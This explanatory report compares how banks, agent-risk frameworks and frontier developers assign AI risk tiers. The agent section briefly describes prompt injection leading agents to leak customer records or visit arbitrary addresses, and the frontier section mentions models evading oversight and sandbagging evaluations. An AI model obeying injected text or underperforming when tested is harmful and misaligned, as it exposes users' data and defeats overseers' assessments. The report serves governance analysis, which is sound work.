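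Supervisors want the separation because builders are poor judges of their own models. A team that has worked on a model for a year wants to see it launched, and if it overlooked a flaw in the data while building, it will probably overlook it again while testing. American regulators call the remedy "effective challenge". Challengers need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. A junior validator who finds an error in the bank's most profitable model may have the expertise and independence but still be overruled.

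OSFI expects the review to be independent of development, and says the reviewer's tasks may include confirming or challenging the risk rating. In a US agency, an official's written finding is enough to lower the tier. In a bank with a good second line, the people who want the tool may propose its rating but do not make the final decision.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators say that internal audit should generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, rather than repeat the validation. For example, an auditor might draw 30 models from the lowest tier and check what each one does. If five of them influenced lending decisions, the auditor would have found a problem with the bank's ratings that validators would have missed, because low-rated models get little or no validation.

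The arrangement is slow and expensive. A small bank with two analysts can't easily assign one to challenge the other, and validators usually know less about a model than its builders do. Both the American and the Canadian regulators allow outside reviewers, and the Americans add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the department is structured. Under SR 26-2, an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished, if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks could easily come to use this exception routinely, since few business managers think their own needs can wait.

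### Buying a model the bank cannot inspect

Validation is hardest when the bank buys a general-purpose model. A validator normally examines a model's design and the data used to build it. The supplier of a large language model may reveal little about either, and even full access might not help much, because nobody can work out from billions of parameters how the model will answer a question about mortgage arrears.

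Regulators do not accept this as an excuse. Under the American guidance, a bank should still validate a purchased model and understand its design and development data, even though the supplier may withhold code, data and methods. That guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but the Canadian and Singaporean texts do. Canada's OSFI wants banks to rate externally developed models "on a standalone basis", which seems to rule out adopting the supplier's rating. In Singapore, institutions will be accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

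The bank can still test the model in its own use, as it did with the 200 questions, but the results apply only to the version it tested. Suppose the supplier releases a new version, and the bank finds 12 errors in a fresh set of 200 questions, up from 6. The increase could be due to chance. If both versions really had an error rate of 4.5%, a gap of six or more errors would still turn up nearly one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 6%, the bank would need about 750 questions for each version. A bank with many uses and a supplier that releases new versions every few months would spend a lot of time testing. It can reduce the work by negotiating a contract that keeps the old version available until the bank has finished testing.

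A shared supplier also creates a risk that separate ratings can miss. Suppose a bank runs 40 low-rated tools on the same language model, and an update makes the model more likely to overlook the word "not" in long documents. All 40 tools get worse on the same day. SR 26-2 tells banks to assess models in aggregate as well as one by one, looking for shared data, assumptions and dependencies. OSFI's minimum list of inventory fields includes each model's dependencies, so a bank that filled in that field could find all 40 tools with one search.

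### What outsiders can see

An outsider can learn much less about a bank's ratings than about a federal agency's. OSFI describes the inventory as a basis for reports to management and regulators, and neither E-23 nor SR 26-2 calls for banks to publish it. Reporters can't question individual labels in a bank's inventory as they could in the US government's, so the public must rely on supervisors to notice if a bank rates too many of its models low.

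Supervisors publish some of what they learn, mostly as general lessons. MAS based *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) on a review of banks' practices, including how they list and rate their AI. In March 2026 it published a handbook with case studies, developed with a 24-member consortium that included banks and insurers. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority issued guidance with examples of good and poor practice, meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Such examples help a bank improve its own ratings but don't let anyone compare them with another bank's. A rating that looks careful on its own may look lax next to a competitor's rating of the same purchased model.

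## Software agents: tiers set by access and autonomy

An AI agent carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. An organisation that sets risk tiers by purpose alone can miss much of an agent's risk, because two agents with the same purpose can have very different powers.

A shop might use an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, averaging $80 each, and the agent might wrongly approve 2% of them. If the agent only drafts recommendations, a clerk can catch most of the 20 daily mistakes before the shop pays out. If an agent with the same purpose, model and error rate issues the refunds itself, the shop loses $1,600 a day until someone notices.

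The risk also depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that reads customers' emails may encounter prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate it, such as an instruction to send other customers' details to an outside address. The attacker gains little if the agent can look up only the order in question. If it can search the whole customer database and send email, it could leak every record, and nobody can take the emails back. Google and several Singaporean government agencies tested a related attack on an agent that operates a web browser. The agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told it to, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

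### The TrustX framework

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is one attempt to build these properties into a tier. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can step in | No real-time oversight |
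| Decision scope | One task | A department or function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
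| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Internal or confidential data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines some data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts |
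| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes |

The assessor also picks an autonomy level, from L1 (the user directs every action) to L5 (the user can only watch). An agent goes in Tier 3, the highest, if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. It goes in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It goes in Tier 1 if every dimension scores 1. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 moves a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2. A system of several agents takes the highest tier among them.

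Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an agent's highest score alone determines its tier. They write that averaging helps to separate low from medium risk, but an agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score of 2, which already puts it in Tier 2.

As on the Australian grid, using the highest score keeps low scores from hiding a high one, but it also puts more systems in the upper tiers. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of scores, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2 and the other 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but of the seven examples that Liu and colleagues give, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. They expected a tool that only suggests code to be in Tier 1, but it was placed in Tier 2 because it reads internal source code and remembers the session.

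Tier 1 controls include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Examples of Tier 3 controls are third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and a Tier 3 agent may also need the board's approval. A company with most of its agents in Tier 3 would have to pay for these controls many times over or skip some of them.

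Liu and colleagues score a transaction agent, which handles purchases, payments and claims, as an example. They give it 2 for autonomy, persistence and data sensitivity, and 1 for the other nine dimensions. The total is 15, the average is 1.25 and the highest score is 2, so the agent goes in Tier 2. But a 1 for action authority is for agents that only read or advise, and this one makes payments, which the rubric scores as 3. Liu and colleagues also describe it as using account history from earlier sessions, which fits long-term memory (3) better than memory within a session (2). Correcting either score moves the agent to Tier 3. Since Liu and colleagues placed an agent one tier too low with their own rubric, a busy product manager will probably make similar mistakes.

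Liu and colleagues report no trial in a working organisation. They call their scores illustrative and base them on typical deployments rather than particular systems. Members of their community stress-tested a list of coding-assistant capabilities, but that list doesn't affect the tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, but they don't measure how often this happens.

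The rubric also has no dimension for what a decision is about. Credit decisions appear only in a checklist of extra factors, which influences the recommended controls but not the tier. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore get the same scores as one that ranks office chair suppliers, if both handle confidential data. An organisation would do better to classify each agent twice, by purpose and by access, and use the higher tier.

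### Formulas that give access a weight

Other researchers combine access with other factors in a formula. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for agents in banks:

$$\text{risk} = 0.6 \times (\text{impact} \times \text{autonomy}) + 0.4 \times \text{tool score}$$

Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds points to the tool score, from 0.5 if it only reads internal data to 5 if it makes irreversible changes such as wire transfers. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score at 20 so that a long list of harmless tools doesn't inflate the result. Tools can therefore contribute at most 8 points to the total, and an agent needs 15.2 to leave the lowest tier. Their document indexer, with 60 read-only tools, scores 9.2 and correctly stays in the lowest tier.

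The same limit can put a dangerous agent in too low a tier. A payments agent might have the maximum impact of 10, one irreversible tool and an autonomy score of 2, meaning each payment goes through after a set time unless a person intervenes. Its score would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, so it would also stay in the lowest tier. The TrustX rule would put it in Tier 3 because it has authority to execute transactions. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their method only on a simulated inventory of 17 agents.

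Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, offer a more elaborate formula. They apply it to 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data, in any kind of AI system. They rate likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) from 0 to 5 and convert the product into a severity value, which they combine with five modifiers between 0 and 1:

$$U = 1 - e^{-3LI/25}$$

$$\text{score} = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R$$

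*C* is context sensitivity, *G* is governance level, *T* is technical exposure, *E* is public exposure and *R* is residual risk. For prompt injection in a public chatbot or summariser, Muhammad and colleagues set likelihood at 5 and impact at 4, so *U* is 0.909 and contributes 0.318. The modifiers are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, and together contribute 0.4375. The total is 0.756, which is in the High band (0.70 to 0.84).

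The inputs are too imprecise to justify scores with three decimal places. The likelihood of 5 comes from how often prompt injection appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, not from attacks on this chatbot. Assessors choose the modifiers by judgement. For example, false outputs in the same chatbot score 0.705, which is High. An assessor who set the context at 0.60 instead of 0.70, still within the default range, would get 0.690, which is Moderate, and no measurement could show which assessor was right. When Muhammad and colleagues varied the inputs at random, the scores had standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015, so even the second decimal place is uncertain. Those simulations understate the uncertainty because they cover only the ranges the researchers chose, not the disagreements between real assessors. Reporting only the name of the band, with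 a note when a score is close to a boundary, would better reflect how imprecise the scores are.

There are also problems with the formula itself, apart from the usual weakness of multiplying ranks:

- The modifiers alone give the chatbot 0.438, so a vulnerability with zero likelihood still scores that much. The worst possible one scores 0.770. Two of the five bands, Minimal and Critical, are out of reach.
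- *G* rises when outsiders audit an organisation's AI management, so a company that improves its governance can raise its own risk score.
- Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering *R* from 0.60 to 0.55 raised some scores by 0.02 to 0.03. Under their formula, it would lower them by 0.0075.

CORTEX's main gap for agents is that it has no term for permissions. If the chatbot were allowed to make payments, an assessor might raise technical exposure from 0.60 to 0.80, the top of the default range. That would add 0.02 to the prompt injection score and leave it in the same band.

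### Singapore's guidance

The Singapore government launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current text is version 1.5, which IMDA published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. IMDA asks organisations to consider an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) separately from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). The framework contains no score or fixed tiers. A coding agent that may change any file but needs approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy.

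IMDA then lists factors that affect the impact of a failure, including the field of use, access to sensitive data and external systems, whether the agent can change data as well as read it, and whether its actions are reversible. Other factors, such as autonomy and the complexity of the task, affect the likelihood of a failure. Version 1.5 added the complexity of the whole system and reliance on outside suppliers. The list includes the field of use, so it covers purpose as well as access, unlike the TrustX rubric. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, two organisations could follow the guidance and still treat the same agent differently.

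Some companies have turned factors like these into tiers. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent and sorted requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA describes the result:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
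| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to account codes | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos assigns a tier to each action, so one agent can have different freedoms for different jobs. This is more precise than giving the whole agent a single tier, and it keeps engineers' time for the tickets that need them. The weak point is the claim that every Tier 1 action is reversible. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll files, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the person may already have read the salaries. Because audits happen only every two weeks, the person might also have plenty of time to copy the files. It is also unclear how an access request in Tier 1 differs from a change to permissions in Tier 3.

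### How an agent outgrows its tier

An agent's access tends to grow because each addition makes the agent more useful. Liu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. It scores 2 for both persistence and data sensitivity and 1 for everything else, so it starts in Tier 2. The table applies their rule to four separate changes. The first two come from their example, and the other two are invented.

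| Change | Scores that rise | New tier |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers conversations from earlier sessions | Persistence to 3 | 3 |
| Reads regulated data, such as medical records | Data sensitivity to 3 | 3 |
| Saves drafts in the document system | Action authority to 2 | 2 |
| Sends emails outside the company | Action authority to 2, reversibility and data egress to 3 | 3 |

An inventory that records only the assistant's purpose would show no change, because that purpose is still to answer questions. An assistant already in Tier 3 because of its memory would stay in that tier if it later gained the power to pay invoices, so a reviewer has to compare the individual scores and controls as well as the tier.

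Permissions can also build up without any formal request. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks its user before it runs a command, and the approval can become permanent for that command or project. After six months of reasonable approvals, the agent may be able to do far more than anyone assessed at the start. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again when a pre-approved command looks suspicious.

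GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, expanded access in planned stages. When it introduced two coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to its own staff and low-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its safeguards before it began offering the agents to other agencies and connecting them to approved tools. Each stage gave GovTech an obvious point at which to reassess the risk, which an organisation doesn't get when permissions accumulate one at a time.

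Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment after any change in an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment. IMDA adds model updates, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements as reasons to review a change. In practice, an organisation should reclassify an agent when:

- it gains a tool, or permission to change data that it could previously only read;
- it gains a data source or a longer memory;
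- someone removes an approval step or raises a spending limit;
- it starts to work with another agent, or a new group of people starts to use it;
- its purpose or underlying model changes;
- an incident shows that the original assessment was wrong.

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's written instructions. That is reasonable for a change of tone, but changing "draft refunds for approval" to "issue refunds under $200" gives the agent authority to spend money. An organisation should judge a change by what it lets the agent do rather than by the size of the edit.

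Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate much of this. In their design, software scans an agent's configuration after every recorded change, and an agent without a valid entry in the inventory can't run. If the supplier releases a new model version, the bank suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. The bank no longer has to rely on a busy owner to report changes, but a harmless update could take a customer service agent offline for days unless the supplier keeps the old version running during the tests.

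### What 480 incidents show about monitoring

Only monitoring would reveal a change of purpose, such as the bank employees' new questions about payment deferrals, because the tools and permissions stay the same and a configuration scan can't detect the change.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, offer some evidence that monitoring is associated with better accountability. They coded 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, covering AI of all kinds, for signs of compliance with several rules, using keywords and other recorded details. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found the other 456. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as compliant or partly compliant with the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor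 high-risk systems after release, against 5.3% of the rest.

The 87.5% is imprecise because it comes from only 24 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. Even the low end is far above 5.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The bigger problem is that Mumtaz and colleagues judged whether an organisation had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that internal monitoring caught was likely to count as compliant with a monitoring rule almost by definition. The gap was much smaller under the broader NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%, although monitoring counts there too.

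The sample is also unrepresentative. If internal monitoring caught 1,000 failures and companies quietly fixed 976, the database would contain at most 24, probably from unusually open companies. Those companies might also keep better records and respond faster for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against reading the difference as an effect of monitoring. Their ratings also depend on what public reports mentioned, and they haven't compared the automated coding with experts' judgements. Many of the incidents predate the EU's adoption of the AI Act in 2024, so the organisations involved could not have broken it.

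The comparison also cannot show whether monitoring prevents harm, because it includes only cases where something had already gone wrong. To find out, researchers would need full inventories from several organisations, including agents that never failed and failures that nobody outside heard about. They could then compare how often monitored and unmonitored agents with similar access cause harm, and how long each failure lasts before someone stops it.

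## Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: tiers set by what a model can do

A frontier safety framework sorts models by their abilities, which an organisation that sorts its agents by access takes as given. The developer picks a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, works out which abilities each would require, and tests whether the model has them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards.

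Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write a framework, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

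### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers four kinds of risk. Three are forms of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D), where a model speeds up the creation of more powerful AI, with misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

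Google's main threshold is the critical capability level. Google sets each one by tracing the most foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". It does not define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars.

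| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security at the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale | 2+ |
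| ML R&D and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 |
| | | Automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The critical level for cyberattacks depends on the expected harm a model would add, compared with a world without generative AI, rather than on particular feats such as breaking into a bank's network unaided. Someone at Google therefore has to judge from test results how much worse the model would make cyberattacks worldwide.

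### A hacking ability, from test to safeguard

Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. For later versions, it repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk.

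The tests are called early warning evaluations. In a cyber test, a developer might ask the model to break into a simulated company network. Google tries to give the model the kind of software tools and computing time that real users would give it, because a bare model can look much weaker than it is. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a break-in. An attacker who can try 20 times, with each attempt independent of the others, has a chance of

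$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

of getting in at least once. A developer that allowed one attempt per task would record the model as a poor hacker.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model doesn't pass the critical level between one assessment and the next. How far below depends on how fast models improve. If a developer expressed everything as a test score, the rule would be

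$$\text{alert threshold} \le \text{critical level} - (\text{monthly progress} \times \text{months until the next assessment})$$

With a critical level of 80 points, progress of 5 points a month and assessments every four months, the alert threshold could be no higher than 60. If progress doubled, the threshold would have to fall to 40. Google can't apply a formula this simple because its thresholds also draw on expert judgement. It says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

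When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the tests turn out to have been too easy, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by making future alerts less likely.

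A model that reaches the critical level needs two kinds of safeguard. The first protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can remove the protections added in training. For cyber capabilities, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", its own addition to a scale from the research organisation RAND. This level may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, teams that watch for insider threats, simulated attacks by well-resourced groups, and round-the-clock incident response. Google accepts that governments might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated cyber defence could limit the damage and that stronger security would slow innovation too much.

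The argument is weaker for CBRN. Google recommends the same level there partly because the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. But if a government's hackers stole the weights and the files later leaked, a small group could download them.

The second kind of safeguard applies to people who use the model through Google's own services. Google may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts, verify users, and pay outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Staff then test whether the safeguards work and estimate the risk that remains. If the model is at a critical level, they must also write a safety case, which argues that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google releases the model only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

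This sequence resembles the one that suits an organisation's own uses of AI, where inherent risk sets the tier and residual risk determines whether the use goes ahead. Google measures a model's ability without safeguards to determine which process applies, and considers safeguards only when deciding whether to release the model. A model below every level needs no further justification, because Google treats its risk as acceptable by definition. A test error that wrongly places a model below every level therefore has the same effect as a wrong answer on a screening form.

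### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the same threshold, and the new model was better at cyber tasks, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas, which analyses AI companies' documents. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro still didn't help attackers enough to reach the critical level, and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

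Two models in a row thus had the same formal status, although the second was more capable. Cyber has no tracked level, so everything between the alert threshold and the critical level falls in one band. Readers need the test scores to see how close a model in that band is to the critical level.

Google released the next generation, Gemini 4 Argon, first to a select group of people who defend computer systems. They got access without the usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program, Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

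A defender may need the same help as an attacker. To prove that a flaw in hospital software is real, a security team may have to show that someone could exploit it, and a model trained to refuse such requests would refuse the security team as well as an attacker. Vetting users allows the model to help defenders while refusing attackers, but a vetted user's account can be stolen. If Google vetted 200 organisations and each had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, it should expect two thefts a year.

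A model's abilities set its level, but the safeguards at that level still depend on who gets the model and for what. Vetted access takes the user into account, and Google's assessors can treat a small private release as less risky than a public one.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses what the model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. For cyberattacks, it covers threat models, an assessment against the critical level, and independent external tests. Google then examined how fully its safeguards cover the dangerous areas and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. In the CBRN tests, Google also considered whether the model could recognise that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperform, which would make a low score weak evidence of low ability.

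### An acceleration threshold that only Google can check

Most of Google's critical levels describe what a model could do. The acceleration level instead requires that a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and that progress has become substantially faster as a result, so Google can confirm that a model has reached this level only after the speed-up has begun. The higher security that Google recommends would arrive late unless an alert came first.

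Google may use records of its own progress as well as tests to assess this level. It reasons that its own experience is a good guide because no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. In the Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was taking over some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Both findings can be true. AI might be doing a lot of the work while progress continues at its old pace, for instance because the remaining problems are harder. The threshold depends on the word "substantially", which has no numerical definition. If a measure of AI progress used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 13, Google has to decide whether that counts as substantial.

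### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Version 2, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, which differ mainly in when safeguards must be ready. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

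The earlier deadline makes sense for the most dangerous models because a company can lose control of a model it never meant to release, for example if someone steals the weights during training. OpenAI also requires security controls during development at the High level, but it doesn't require safeguards against misuse by customers until the model is released.

OpenAI used to have a Medium threshold below High and Critical. METR notes that the o1-preview model reached Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. With only High and Critical left, staff have fewer borderline decisions to make, but outsiders get less warning that a model is approaching High.

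The three companies describe weapons thresholds in different terms. The Anthropic entries below come from version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force until February 2026.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Material risk of significant harm from actors with low to medium resources | Added expected harm from them on a severe scale |
| OpenAI | Enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without a person |
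| Anthropic (2.2) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it | Substantially improves the weapons development of a moderately resourced state |

Suppose a model could help a chemistry student make a known toxin but could not help spread it. OpenAI would probably rate the model High, because its threshold covers creating the threat. Anthropic's lower threshold also required help with using the weapon, so the model might have stayed below it. Google would consider how many people the toxin could plausibly hurt, and might place the model at the tracked level.

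OpenAI measures how much a model helps someone compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents risk from building up unnoticed through models that each seem harmless next to the one before. If ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, each increase would look small, but the tenth model would put the chance ten points above the 2021 baseline. Google prevents the same problem when it sets the level by using a world without generative AI as its baseline. However, when Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do, so risk could again build up through small increases.

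OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's account of how each kind of harm could happen. OpenAI has also announced an outside council to advise on where useful cyber capability ends and misuse begins. The company expects that attackers could misuse any developer's frontier model, and it shares its analysis of attackers with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

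### Anthropic: from safety levels to a looser policy

Anthropic's original design was the strictest on paper. Each capability level had a matching set of safeguards, which the company called an AI Safety Level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. The company could therefore develop more capable models only as fast as it could prepare the safeguards for them.

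Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved away from firm commitments of this kind and towards a process for reaching and defending decisions. It sets out how the company will select outside reviewers, what access they will get and what their reviews will contain. One appendix covers commitments related to competitors, and another contains notes on the old safety levels.

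Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself in its introduction as voluntary and gives one of its aims as ensuring that the benefits of the company's models outweigh their harms to the world. Under a pause rule, the only question is whether the safeguards are ready. Weighing benefits against harms could justify releasing a model with imperfect safeguards if the model also helped to cure diseases, for example, or helped defenders more than attackers. That may sometimes be the right decision, but with such a test an outsider would find it much harder to show that the company had broken its own policy.

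### Which versions apply, and what changed

As of December 2026, the current versions appear to be Google's 3.1, Anthropic's 3.4 and OpenAI's Version 2, which was already in force when METR compared the frameworks a year earlier. Since the beginning of 2025, some changes have made the frameworks stricter and others have made them looser.

Google mostly tightened its framework. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated its misalignment levels as illustrative and gave no explicit rule for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 added such a rule. It also introduced tracked levels, and when a model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness, Google must periodically reassess the misalignment risk, including the risk from sensitive in-house uses. Google also raised its recommended security for the three misuse risks to Level 2+. Google DeepMind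 (2025) said it already applied safeguards before models reached critical levels, so some of the new text may record existing practice.

Anthropic made the biggest change by giving up the design built around a pause, and it has revised its policy most often. It lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 brought the total to five in under five months. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons with the previous text for 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but lists none for 3.0, where readers most needed one.

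### What the twelve published frameworks share

In a December 2025 review, METR checked each company's framework for nine elements. The review used Google's version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the changes made in 2026.

| Element | Frameworks out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company applies the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating it | 12 |
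| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last row is important because a developer that tests casually can stay below almost any threshold, as the example of the 20 break-in attempts shows. Magic and xAI had thresholds but, by METR's count, no stated intention to test for a model's full abilities. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, so it is unclear what they would do about a model that is dangerous before release.

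METR counted whether an element was present, but the elements vary a lot in strength. "Oversight" can mean anything from a named outside auditor to an intention to look into oversight. The count is best read as showing what companies thought they had to address.

The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, the main worry about the application summariser in the earlier examples. The other ten developers could follow their frameworks in full without finding out whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

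Companies also disagree about how precise a threshold should be. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most others, including Microsoft, describe their thresholds in words. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a model could reach a threshold of, say, 70% on a benchmark because the questions leaked into its training data, or without becoming any more useful to an attacker. A verbal description avoids both problems, but it leaves much more room to dispute whether a model has met the threshold.

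### Should tiers measure ability or risk?

A capability is only one ingredient of risk. The extra harm from a model that helps with one type of cyberattack is roughly

$$\text{added harm per year} = \text{attempts} \times \text{increase in chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose 50 criminal groups attack hospitals each year, each successful attack costs $20 million, and a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 6%. The added harm is 50 × 0.04 × $20 million, or $40 million a year. If 500 groups try, it is $400 million. A capability test can help estimate only the rise from 2% to 6%.

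Capability tiers leave out conditions outside the model, which is the main argument for basing tiers on estimated risk instead. Two models with identical test results belong in the same capability tier, even if one is available only to 200 vetted security teams and anyone can download the other. Outside conditions also change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls it inherently difficult to set clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk, because people keep discovering new vulnerabilities and patching old ones. A model that can exploit a widespread flaw is dangerous until everyone has installed the fix, which removes nearly all of the risk without changing the model's ability.

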